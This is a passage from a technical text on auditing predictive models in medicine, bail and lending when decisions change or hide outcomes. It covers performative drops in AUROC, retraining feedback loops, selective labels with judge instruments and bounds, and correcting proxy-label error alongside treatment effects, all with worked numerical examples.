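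When decisions based on a tool's predictions change the outcome, a good tool can look bad. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, took a published model that warns of deterioration in hospital patients and simulated doctors responding to its alerts. As the responses became more frequent and more effective, the model's apparent AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model had not changed. The simulated doctors were preventing the outcomes it predicted, so the remaining cases were mostly patients with low scores. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC alone might withdraw it even though it was helping patients.

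Ansari and colleagues correct the measures by estimating how much the tool has changed the overall outcome rate. Suppose a tool gives alerts for 10% of patients, and 20% of those patients deteriorate. Since the tool was introduced, the share of patients treated has risen from 10% to 16%, and treatment lowers a patient's risk by 50 percentage points. The tool has then lowered the overall rate by 0.06 × 50 = 3 points. If it affects care only through alerts, all of that reduction came from the 10% of patients with alerts. Their rate would otherwise have been 30 points higher, so the true precision is 50% rather than 20%.

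This is precision under the care patients would have received without the tool, which for some would have included treatment. Coston and colleagues instead estimate what precision would be if no one were treated. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that a monitoring target needs a causal definition once a tool affects outcomes, because the definition determines which data and assumptions an analyst needs.

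In simulations with a million patients, the corrected measures closely followed the true ones. But the simulated clinicians did not use information that only they could see, so the simulations left out the confounding most likely to make the correction wrong in practice. If such confounding made the treatment in the example seem to lower risk by 40 points instead of 50, the corrected precision would be 44%.

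By contrast, a harmful tool can look better after its introduction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It decides to treat only those who will live longest according to a model's predictions. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

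Suppose that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. If the two groups are the same size, the new policy of withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours halves their survival rate and raises the model's AUC from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC rises because the policy widens the difference in survival between the two groups.

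Whether a rise in AUC means that patients benefited depends on the earlier policy and on which patients the tool selects. If the hospital had treated nobody before and then treated only patients with a good outlook, a rise would have meant that those patients were doing even better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every such combination for a single yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one. Half of the combinations are harmful and the other half are beneficial.

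Calibration is no safer a guide. In the same setting, they prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after its introduction, then it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. A hospital might therefore be reassured by steady calibration even though the tool hasn't improved outcomes. With many features, though, benefits and harms could cancel out among patients with the same score, so steady calibration wouldn't prove that nothing had changed.

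### Retraining on changed records

If a hospital retrains a model on records that the model has affected, the errors can grow or repeat in a cycle. Suppose the hospital in the first example adopts the observational model and swaps its treatment rates, so that doctors treat 10% of group A and 90% of group B. The recorded risks become 55% for group A and 21% for group B, and the share of all patients who have a stroke rises from 22% to 38%. Retraining on these records puts group A first again. The hospital then swaps the rates back, and the next retraining repeats the original mistake of putting group B first.

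Retraining may also settle on a stable but unhelpful score. If a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and the chance of treatment equals the score, repeated retraining will converge on a score of about 36%. This score correctly predicts the recorded risk, but it understates the risk without treatment and leads to too little care. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) use a similar example to argue that stability is not always desirable.

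A third possibility is a loop that makes a prediction come true. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that refuses ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. A model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO and they die, so the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO has improved in the meantime, the hospital can't learn that from these patients' records.

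In *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), models that accounted for the effect of their predictions were sometimes much more accurate, but choosing predictions for accuracy could still lead to too much or too little care. For example, if a patient has an even chance of surviving with treatment and no chance without it, the most accurate policy is to predict death and withhold treatment, because that prediction is certain to be correct.

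A counterfactual model avoids these loops under the assumptions that justified it. The score depends only on recorded features, so adjusting for them also blocks the new path D ← D_A ← X → Y. In the stroke example, untreated patients have risks of 60% and 30% whichever group doctors favour. But the model also needs positivity, meaning that some patients of every kind go untreated. A successful tool may leave very few untreated patients of some kinds, or none if the hospital treats everyone above a fixed score.

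A randomised trial supplies the missing cases. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) notes that analysts usually test a model on the trial's untreated patients and discard the rest. Its method also uses the treated patients, weighting them to resemble the people who would, or would not, have had the outcome without treatment. The paper applies this method to a trial at Michigan Medicine that randomised follow-up phone calls for 1,518 discharged patients. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer model predicted readmission better than its current one. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, testing on untreated patients alone required a trial of more than 1,000 people, while the new method required about 200.

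That saving doesn't prove that the estimates are right, because a biased method, simply averaging the results from treated and untreated patients, required only about 500 patients. Better evidence comes from a second dataset, in which laboratories had tested each patient's infection against two antibiotics, so the outcome under either treatment was known. In samples of up to 1,000 patients, the new method ranked models more accurately than a test on untreated patients alone, while the simple average ranked them less accurately.

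Hospitals can instead create a hold-out set, a randomly chosen group of patients whose doctors don't see the score, and retrain the model only on them. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proposed this and warned that these patients lose any benefit of the tool. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) points out that they can still receive every treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend the practice because the score would otherwise get worse for everybody. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that with a well-chosen hold-out size the total cost grows more slowly than the population: eight times as many patients would mean about four times the cost.

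The main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. If doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, a model retrained on all the records will underestimate those women's risk. The records of women who had a score but no aspirin are not an adequate substitute for a hold-out set, because the score influenced which women got aspirin.

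A hold-out set removes the effect of the tool but not the effect of the decisions doctors would make anyway. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that some women in the original pre-eclampsia data may already have received aspirin because their doctors were worried about them. In the stroke example, doctors who don't see the score would still treat 90% of group A and 10% of group B, and a model retrained on their patients would again estimate risks of 15% and 29%. To estimate the risk without treatment, the hospital would still have to train on the untreated patients in the hold-out set and adjust for the features that influenced the doctors' treatment decisions.

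## Missing outcomes and information the records lack

Every stroke patient in the last section had a recorded outcome, whether or not they were treated. Bail records lack outcomes for detained defendants, because a court can find out whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit a crime while free only if a judge releases them.

To isolate this problem, let D = 1 mean release, and let Y be whether the defendant would fail in one of these ways if released (written as Y(1) in earlier sections). Assume that the records are accurate where they exist. The judge's decision can't change an outcome defined this way, so D has no arrow to Y. D has an arrow to the label indicator S because only released defendants have recorded outcomes. The recorded features X affect both D and Y. How much an analyst can learn about the detained defendants depends on whether unrecorded information U also affects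 both.

### Missing at random, or for an unrecorded reason

Suppose first that judges see only the recorded features, as they might if they decided from the file without a hearing. The only path between S and Y is then S ← D ← X → Y, and adjusting for X blocks it. Released and detained defendants with the same record have the same risk:

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1)

Statisticians call such outcomes missing at random given X, even though the judges aren't choosing at random. An analyst can train a model on released defendants and test it with the doubly robust estimator from the last section, with release taking the place of non-treatment. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends this kind of test to a model that will be used on a population with a different mix of cases.

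If judges also react to a defendant's demeanour, as in the earlier bail example, the path S ← D ← U → Y stays open after adjustment for X, so the outcomes are missing not at random.

Karthika Mohan and Judea Pearl developed a general theory of diagrams for missing data, in which every incomplete variable has its own indicator like S. An analyst can use d-separation to check whether the indicator is independent of the missing values, given the recorded ones. Mohan and Pearl also showed that some quantities are recoverable even when values are missing not at random, so the analyst has to check the particular diagram to see whether a quantity is recoverable. In the bail diagram with U, the risk isn't recoverable without further assumptions.

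U can cause this problem even if it doesn't affect the decision. The patient who left her insurance plan in March has no full-year cost on record, whatever her doctor decided, and a loan applicant who turns down an offer has no repayment record. Randomising the decision would not supply these missing outcomes. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) covers cases where S shares an unrecorded cause with the outcome but the decision does not.

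Doctors have long known a similar problem as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) cites a 1983 paper on it by Begg and Greenes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a cancer, and a new blood test is positive for 80 of them and for 90 of the 900 without it. Doctors biopsy everyone with a positive result and a tenth of those with a negative one. If they choose that tenth at random, they should find two of the 20 cancers that the blood test missed. The test caught 80 of the 82 cancers confirmed by biopsy, so its sensitivity appears to be 98% when it is really 80%.

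The correction is easy here because the lottery makes the biopsies missing at random given the test result. Counting each biopsied person with a negative result ten times turns the two missed cancers into 20 and gives the right answer. But if doctors chose people who had lost weight for biopsy, they might find ten of the missed cancers. Counting each one ten times would give 100 missed cancers and a sensitivity of 44%, so the correction would make the test look far worse than it is.

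### Two judges and a hundred identical files

In this example, 100 defendants have identical recorded features. Half are low-risk, with a 20% chance of failing if released, and half are high-risk, with a 60% chance. A strict judge and a more lenient one can each partly tell the two groups apart in the courtroom. The table shows what each judge would do with the same 100 people.

| | Low-risk | High-risk | All |
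|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Expected failures if everyone were released | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Released by the strict judge | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Failures among them | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Released by the lenient judge | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Failures among them | 10 | 24 | 34 |

The strict judge's records show 14 failures among 50 releases, or 28%, but the true risk is 40%. A model trained on these records would give all hundred defendants a score of 0.28, and the score would look well calibrated on new defendants the same judge released.

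An analyst who knows nothing about the 50 detained defendants can still bound the risk. If none of them would have failed, there are 14 failures in all, and if every one would have, there are 64, so the risk lies between 0.14 and 0.64. Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules*, stress that such a range, unlike a confidence interval, doesn't shrink to nothing as the data grow. A million more files from the strict judge would still leave it 50 percentage points wide.

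The lenient judge's files give a much narrower range by the same reasoning, from 34% to 44%, because only ten outcomes are missing. If chance alone decides which judge hears which case, both judges see the same mix of defendants. Her range then applies to his defendants too, and the 28% in his records is too low.

### The assignment of judges as an instrument

The diagram needs one more variable for this, the judge who hears the case. Call it J, with an arrow J → D. Economists call such a variable an instrument, and Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, give three conditions for it:

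- Judges with similar cases must differ in how often they release people. (This is the arrow J → D, and the records can confirm it.)
- Among defendants with the same X, the judge must be independent of U and of the outcome on release.
- The judge must affect the recorded outcome only through the decision and the true outcome.

Random assignment satisfies most of the second condition. Assignment can depend on recorded features as long as the analyst adjusts for them, for example when one courtroom handles all the drug cases. The condition fails if a clerk reads the files and sends the worrying ones to an experienced judge.

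Chen, Li and Mao note that the third condition holds automatically here, because the decision and the true outcome fully determine the entry in the records. They are right, but the second condition may still fail in practice. If the lenient judge also orders weekly check-ins for the people she releases, they may behave better than if her colleague had released them. "The outcome on release" then means different things in the two courtrooms, and J affects Y even if a lottery assigns cases to judges.

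With any number of judges, the analyst works out a range from each judge's files and keeps what the ranges have in common:

highest P(Y = 1, S = 1 | X, J = j) ≤ P(Y = 1 | X) ≤ lowest [P(Y = 1, S = 1 | X, J = j) + P(S = 0 | X, J = j)]

This range can't be wider than the share of such defendants whom the most lenient judge detains. If the ranges have no value in common, and the gap is too big to be chance, at least one of the assumptions is false.

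Chen, Li and Mao also prove when the instrument gives an exact answer. For two judges, their formula divides the difference in failures by the difference in releases. In the example, that gives (34 − 14) / (90 − 50), or 50%, which is wrong and outside the range just calculated. The formula requires one judge's extra leniency to be unrelated to the risk that the records don't show, but here the lenient judge releases an extra ten low-risk defendants and an extra 30 high-risk ones. If she had released an extra ten of each, the formula would have given (22 − 14) / (70 − 50), which is the correct 40%. Judges who release more people usually do so by accepting more risk, so the condition looks doubtful for bail, and Chen, Li and Mao call the assumptions for an exact answer overly strong.

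If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the 50% is the failure rate of the 40 people whom only the lenient judge would release. Economists call this assumption monotonicity, and the ranges don't depend on it. Rambachan and colleagues consider it particularly unlikely to hold when the instrument is the assignment of decision-makers. For example, one judge may be more lenient on drug charges and another on violence.

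Extrapolation is another way to get an exact answer. Rambachan and colleagues attribute it to Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, who used it to study bail judges. They estimated the failure rate for a hypothetical judge who releases everyone by extending the pattern across real judges. In the example, the failure rate among released defendants is 28% for a judge who releases half and 37.8% for one who releases 90%. A straight line through those two points reaches 40.2% at full release, which is very close to the true rate.

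That is partly luck. A line through the numbers of failures per hundred defendants (14 and then 34) reaches 39, but the data don't determine which line to draw. With dozens of judges, the analyst can see the shape of the curve up to the release rate of the most lenient judge and has to extrapolate the rest. The extrapolation is short if that judge releases 90% of defendants. If no judge releases more than 60%, the answer depends mostly on which curve the analyst chooses.

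### Contraction

Sometimes the aim is to find out whether a model would choose better than the judges. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, introduced a method called contraction that compares the two without estimating any missing outcomes. It works as follows:

1. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judge released. All of them have recorded outcomes.
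2. Rank them by the model's predicted risk, and "detain" the riskiest until the release rate falls to that of a stricter judge.
3. Count the failures among those who remain, and compare them with the stricter judge's failures in an equally large caseload.

The files in the example are identical, so the model cannot rank the defendants and has to drop 40 of the lenient judge's 90 releases at random. That leaves 50 people and about 18.9 expected failures, whereas the strict judge releases 50 people with only 14 failures. Contraction therefore correctly measures the benefit of what the strict judge notices in the courtroom. An analyst who trusted the score of 0.28 would have expected 14 failures from any 50 of these defendants and concluded that the model was as good as the judge.

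Even so, 18.9 slightly understates the model's failures. If the model chose 50 of the hundred at random, 20 would be expected to fail. The estimate is lower because it excludes the ten high-risk defendants whom the lenient judge detained. Rambachan and colleagues make the general point that contraction returns only one of the values compatible with the data. Here those values range from 17 to 22 failures. The method also can't evaluate a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge does, and a single judge's caseload may be small.

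Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied these ideas to bail in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. In their simulation, ranking defendants by predicted risk could reduce crime, which they define to include failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduce the number detained by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

The model would have released some people whom judges had detained, so the simulation behind these headline figures assumed that their outcomes would have matched those of released defendants with similar records. If judges had good reasons for detaining them that the records don't show, the true gains are smaller. Contraction, a check that doesn't rely on this assumption, also favoured the model over at least some judges, which supports the direction of the result more firmly than its size. Chen, Li and Mao cite a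 later study by Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi that extended the approach to immigration detention, using the chance assignment of people to prisons instead of the assignment of judges.

### Limiting how different the missing cases can be

Many organisations have no random assignment to exploit, and a range as wide as 0.14 to 0.64 may be useless to them. Missing at random, at the other extreme, is often unbelievable. Rambachan and colleagues work between the two. They let the analyst state how much the risk of unselected cases could differ from that of selected cases with the same features. If δ(x) is that difference, then

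P(Y = 1 | x) = P(Y = 1 | x, D = 1) + P(D = 0 | x) · δ(x)

When δ is zero, the equation gives the missing-at-random answer, which is 0.28 for the strict judge. The detained defendants in the example have a risk of 52%, so δ is 0.24 and the equation gives 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.40. An analyst who doesn't know their risk might assume that detained defendants are at least as risky as released ones with the same file and at most twice as risky, which gives a range of 0.28 to 0.42.

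Data can provide limits on δ. The lenient judge's files imply that δ for the strict judge lies between 0.12 and 0.32. A lender can sometimes see whether refused applicants defaulted on other credit, and a hospital can see what later happened to patients it didn't test. These proxy outcomes also limit δ, although they may contain errors.

Older methods of this kind require the analyst to judge how strongly an unrecorded factor could have influenced past decisions. Rambachan and colleagues find that hard to judge when other people made the decisions. It seems easier to ask a loan officer how much worse refused applicants might have done than approved ones, though her answer may still be wrong.

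Uncertainty about the missing outcomes carries over to every measure of a model's performance. Suppose a model flags 100 people and leaves another 100 unflagged, and the limits imply a failure rate between 50% and 70% in the flagged group and between 20% and 30% in the unflagged group. Recall, the share of failures that the model flags, is lowest when the flagged group has its lowest rate and the unflagged group its highest, which gives 50/80, or 63%. The opposite combination gives 70/90, or 78%. Because the missing outcomes appear in both the numerator and the denominator, Rambachan and colleagues need a special optimisation method for the general case. Mean squared error is simpler because the missing outcomes appear in it only once.

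They applied this to the Australian loan data described earlier. An analysis that ignored unrecorded information suggested that a benchmark credit score was more accurate for higher-income applicants. They then relaxed the assumption step by step until the data were compatible with no difference between income groups, and reported that point as the breakdown level. Readers can judge whether refused applicants plausibly differ by that much. Changing the assumption also changed which applicants the models rated as safe, so the choice matters to applicants as well as auditors.

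An organisation that has only a range for each option must still choose between them, and the data don't determine which attitude it should take to the uncertainty. Hruza and colleagues distinguish three attitudes in a medical setting. Suppose treatment A would help between 50% and 60% of patients of some kind, and treatment B between 40% and 90%. An optimist compares the best cases and picks B. A pessimist compares the worst cases and picks A. Someone with the third attitude minimises the most they could lose by choosing wrongly. A could help up to 40 percentage points fewer patients than B, while B could help at most 20 points fewer than A, so this person also picks B.

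If the range is too wide to decide comfortably, the organisation can pay to find out some of the missing outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives a method for choosing which ones when the goal is to limit a model's average loss in its worst cases. It ranks each kind of missing outcome by how much finding it out would narrow the range, divided by the cost of doing so.

### Fairness and accuracy when labels are missing

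Regulators often need to know whether a better algorithm exists. Under American employment law, a selection practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if another practice would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies whether a better algorithm exists using a fairness-accuracy frontier. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other algorithm using the same information can reduce the error rate in either of two groups, or the fairness gap between them, without increasing another of these three measures.

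Missing outcomes make both the algorithm's position and the frontier uncertain. A guess about those outcomes that makes the current algorithm look good also changes what other algorithms could achieve, so an auditor has to use the same guess for the position and the frontier in every comparison.

Liu, Molinari and Velez solve this without assuming anything about who has a recorded outcome, provided that accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means similar approval rates in both groups. This definition of fairness helps a great deal because approval rates don't depend on outcomes, so the auditor can calculate them exactly. Suppose a lender approves ten applicants from each group whose risk of default is between 60% and 90%, whatever the missing outcomes are, and refuses ten from each group whose risk is between 5% and 20%. Approving the second set instead of the first reduces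 errors in both groups and leaves the approval rates unchanged. When the data show in this way that the current algorithm can be improved, the method constructs one alternative that is better under every possible set of missing outcomes.

If outcomes are missing at random given X, and every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome recorded, the data determine a single frontier between accuracy and fairness, however the two are measured. Liu, Molinari and Velez give confidence sets for this frontier and a test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. They haven't yet applied the methods to real cases. A lender whose staff interview applicants would struggle to defend the missing-at-random version in court, and the version without that assumption may often rule nothing out.

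### Information available in training but not in use

Sometimes the training data include U, and only the finished model has to do without it. A research team might code judges' hearing notes for past cases, although no one will have time to code them for new ones. Statisticians call this runtime confounding. Training on released defendants with X alone would repeat the strict judge's error, but the analyst can use U first and average over it afterwards:

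P(Y = 1 | X) = Σᵤ P(Y = 1 | X, U = u, S = 1) · P(U = u | X)

In the example, released low-risk defendants fail 20% of the time and released high-risk defendants fail 60% of the time. Half of all defendants with this file are low-risk and half are high-risk, so if all of them were released, the expected failure rate would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40. This calculation uses only the strict judge's files, but it requires notes on both detained and released defendants, and some releases of each type. The finished model then predicts 0.40 from X without the notes.

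Schubert and colleagues show how badly a model can go wrong when developers lack that information. They study acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks. Some forms show clearly on an electrocardiogram (ECG), but others may not. Only an invasive test, in which doctors pass a catheter into the heart's arteries, gives a definite diagnosis.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a form of the disease that the ECG can't show, whether their ECG looks normal or not. Another 30% of those with an abnormal ECG have a visible form. Doctors test half of the patients with an abnormal ECG, regardless of symptoms. Among patients with a normal ECG, they test only those with worrying symptoms, who include everyone with the hidden form and a tenth of the rest. Out of 100 patients with a normal ECG, they test 19 and find disease in 10, or 53% of those tested.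 Out of 100 with an abnormal ECG, they test 50 and find disease in 20, or 40%.

A model trained on tested patients will learn that a normal ECG indicates a higher risk of disease than an abnormal one. Among untested patients, the disease rate is zero for those with normal ECGs and 40% for those with abnormal ones, so the model ranks their risk in reverse. The error arises because testing (S) is a collider on the path X → S ← U → Y, where X is the ECG, U the symptoms and Y the disease.

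Schubert and colleagues looked for this reversal in emergency patients at an American hospital. They adapted three large ECG models to predict whether a patient would need a stent or bypass, using only patients who had the invasive test. The models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients. In 65,854 visits without the test, their AUROCs for predicting a major cardiac event or death within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

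The choice of label made a large difference. Using records from a hospital in Chongqing where every patient had the invasive test, Schubert and colleagues trained separate models for different forms of the disease and applied them to the untested American patients. The model for blocked arteries, which usually show on an ECG, had an AUROC of 0.709. The model for unstable angina, which may not show, had an AUROC of 0.310, and the rate of serious events fell from 34.3% in the lowest tenth of its scores to 5.7% in the highest. A model for all forms together had an AUROC of 0.517, because it gave high scores both to ECGs with real signs of disease and to some with patterns that resembled disease only among tested patients.

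The comparison is imperfect because tested and untested patients had different outcomes to predict. Untested people can die within a month from causes unrelated to a missed heart problem, and some may have been too frail for the procedure. But the models for visible disease faced the same outcome in the same patients and did well, so a poor choice of outcome can't easily explain the whole reversal. In a simulation that supports this conclusion, the ranking reversed only when some disease was invisible on the ECG and doctors also chose whom to test by symptoms. Reweighting the tested patients by their ECGs alone did not prevent the reversal, but reweighting them by their true probability of being tested, which included the symptoms, brought the ranking back above chance.

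### Experts as a substitute for missing outcomes

All of these methods need someone to have released, treated or tested at least a few cases of each kind. When every expert refuses the same kind of case, no outcomes exist for it, and correcting for selection is impossible even if the records contain everything the experts knew. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova fill this gap by treating experts' agreement as a label, as described earlier. They add cases that experts almost always reject to the training data, labeled with the bad outcome.

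This is a strong assumption, because the risk for defendants whom every judge detains could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the method sets it to 1. Whether that is safe depends on why the judges agree. Cardiologists who would all refuse to operate on a certain kind of patient may be relying on physiology and on evidence from earlier decades, when surgeons did operate. Judges who never release people on a certain charge never see how such people behave after release, so they could all be wrong without finding out. They could also agree because a law requires detention. The 2018 paper suggests that developers who are unsure why the experts agree should use the added labels only to evaluate a model, not to train it.

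Experts can also give probabilities for individual cases. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, it is unknown whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, mostly because doctors and families withdrew life support or another condition, such as organ failure, intervened. Of the other 1,068 patients, 726 recovered. Without assumptions about those unknown outcomes, the share of all patients who would have recovered with continued treatment could be anywhere from 29% to 86%.

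Some earlier models counted the 1,429 patients as failures to recover, which mostly trains a model to predict when doctors will stop treatment. Shen and colleagues instead used assessments from an earlier study, in which three to five experts read a summary of each of these patients and estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. They trained models that differed in how much weight they gave these estimates. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

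| Weight on expert estimates | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

A hospital could not tell these models apart by AUROC alone, but for the patients whose outcomes are unknown, the first model's probabilities differ from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points. The model was trained on a group in which 68% of people recovered, so its predictions were also optimistic for patients whose doctors thought recovery unlikely.

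Agreement with the experts came with a large loss of accuracy on known outcomes. Giving every patient with a known outcome the same 68% chance would produce a Brier score of about 0.22. The moderate model does slightly worse than this on the same patients, and the strong model does much worse. Some loss is expected if doctors continued treatment for patients who looked more hopeful in ways the data omit, because the correct probability for everyone with given features is then lower than the recovery rate among those they continued to treat. But the strong model also lowered its predictions for patients who recovered, and for a group whom every expert had given more than a 1% chance. Small differences around 1% can influence whether a family continues treatment.

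Nobody can tell which model is closest to the truth, because the experts may share the pessimism that led to the withdrawals. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the experts' estimates as informed opinion. However, decisions to limit treatment vary between doctors and hospitals, so patients whose care continued at a less restrictive hospital could provide a check on the experts, much as the lenient judge's releases did for the strict judge. This would work only if patients' chances of recovery were unrelated to which hospital the ambulance took them to.

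## Correcting proxy error and decision effects together

Each correction described so far assumes that the other problems are absent. The formula that turns recorded cost back into medical need uses the same error rates, α and β, whatever care a patient received. Training on untreated patients gives the risk without treatment only if the recorded outcome is the one that matters. Guerdan and colleagues point out that enrolment can raise a patient's costs while improving her health, so the clinic's records have both problems. In the diagram, the decision D therefore has an arrow to the true outcome Y* and another directly to the proxy Y.

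Because of the direct arrow, an analyst can't make the two corrections separately. A care manager who books check-ups adds to the bills of patients who turn out to be well, which raises α. She also brings in very ill patients who would otherwise have stayed at home and cost little, which lowers β. Each decision therefore needs its own error rates, α₀ and β₀ for patients outside the programme and α₁ and β₁ for patients in it.

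### Error rates inside and outside the programme

In their paper on counterfactual prediction, Guerdan and colleagues estimated these rates for the hospital programme from the artificial data that Obermeyer's team released after its audit. They counted a patient's cost as high if it was above the 55th percentile, the programme's cut-off for referral to a doctor. They applied the same cut-off to the number of active chronic conditions, which they used as a measure of need.

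| Patients | Number | False positive rate (α) | False negative rate (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled | 48,332 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Enrolled | 452 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

Suppose that half of each group had high need. With these rates, 49% of the unenrolled patients and 76% of the enrolled ones would have high costs. An analyst who corrected both figures with the rates for the whole population (0.37 and 0.38) would get 48% for the unenrolled, which is close to the true 50%, but an impossible 154% for the enrolled.

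Guerdan and colleagues consider the gap consistent with closer medical supervision of enrolled patients. But nobody randomised enrolment, and they acknowledge that unmeasured confounders could also explain the gap. Recorded features could explain it too. Patients were enrolled largely because their predicted costs were high, so they would probably have cost more than other patients with the same number of conditions even without the programme. The cut-off for high need also groups patients just above it with patients far above it. If the enrolled patients in that group were sicker than the rest, cost would miss fewer of them even if the programme had no effect.

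Less than 1% of the patients were enrolled, so the rates for the whole population are nearly the same as those for the unenrolled. A developer who wants only the risk without the programme could use the whole-population rates with little error. The difference matters for anyone estimating the risk with the programme, or the programme's effect. It probably doesn't undermine the audit's findings on race, because Obermeyer's team found that the programme's effects did not differ by race.

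### A helpful programme that looks harmful

Suppose the clinic runs a trial with 1,000 patients who have identical records, and a coin toss decides who enters the programme.

| | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| High need | 250 (50%) | 150 (30%) |
| False positive rate (α) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| False negative rate (β) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High cost and high need | 150 | 135 |
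| High cost without high need | 25 | 105 |
| All with high cost | 175 (35%) | 240 (48%) |

The programme lowers the share of patients with high need by 20 percentage points, but the share with high cost rises by 13 points. Randomisation doesn't prevent this because it removes only the arrows into D, and the misleading arrow starts at D.

The usual correction for measurement error enlarges the false increase. Among all 600 patients without high need, 130 had high costs, so the pooled α is 0.217. Among the 400 with high need, 115 had low costs, so the pooled β is 0.288. With these rates, the corrected shares are 27% without the programme and 53% with it, and the false increase grows from 13 points to 26. The formula divides the difference between the groups by 1 − α − β, which is about a half here. As long as α + β is less than 1, this division can enlarge a difference but cannot reverse it.

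With the rates for each decision, the correction works:

Without the programme: (0.35 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.4) = 0.50

With the programme: (0.48 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3 − 0.1) = 0.30

The size of the original mistake follows from a formula that Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, applies to experiments on language models. If p is the true share with the outcome in a group, the proxy overstates that share by

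b = α(1 − p) − βp

and the error in the difference between two groups is the difference between their values of b. Here b is −0.15 without the programme and +0.18 with it, so the estimated effect is 0.33 too high. Crayton notes that equal error rates do not guarantee equal values of b, because p may differ. If both groups had the untreated group's rates, the recorded effect would have the right sign but half the right size.

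High overall accuracy in labelling outcomes does not prevent bias in the estimated effect. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated three annotators labelling adverse events in a drug study with a true effect of 1.0, measured as a regression coefficient. Labels from an annotator who made random errors gave an estimate of about 0.62. The other two annotators were more accurate overall, but one missed events mainly in the treated group, which gave an estimate of 0.37, and the other missed them mainly in the control group, which gave 1.43.

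Correcting only one of the two problems also fails when predicting risk. In the trial, the risk without the programme is 50%, and four ways of training a model give four different estimates.

| What the model learns from | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Everyone's recorded cost | 41.5% |
| Everyone's true need, if someone could measure it | 40% |
| The cost of patients outside the programme | 35% |
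| The cost of patients outside the programme, corrected with α₀ and β₀ | 50% |

Training only on patients outside the programme, which fixed the stroke model, here moves the estimate further from the truth.

### The re-weighted surrogate loss

Two divisions are enough when patients are identical. For patients who differ, Guerdan and colleagues developed a training method that makes both corrections at once. It assumes positivity, as well as consistency and no unrecorded confounding for both the proxy and the target. It also assumes that the recorded features don't affect the chance of an error among cases with the same decision and true outcome, and that α and β sum to less than 1 for each decision.

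Developers train a model by minimising a loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions. Write ℓ(f, 1) for the loss when the model predicts risk f and the outcome occurs, and ℓ(f, 0) for the loss when it doesn't. The developer wants to minimise the average loss for the true outcome but has only the proxy. The method therefore replaces ℓ with a surrogate loss that depends on the proxy:

If Y = 1: ℓ̃(f, 1) = [(1 − α) · ℓ(f, 1) − β · ℓ(f, 0)] / (1 − α − β)

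If Y = 0: ℓ̃(f, 0) = [(1 − β) · ℓ(f, 0) − α · ℓ(f, 1)] / (1 − α − β)

Natarajan and colleagues introduced this kind of loss in 2013, using error rates that were the same for every decision. Here α and β are the error rates for the decision of interest.

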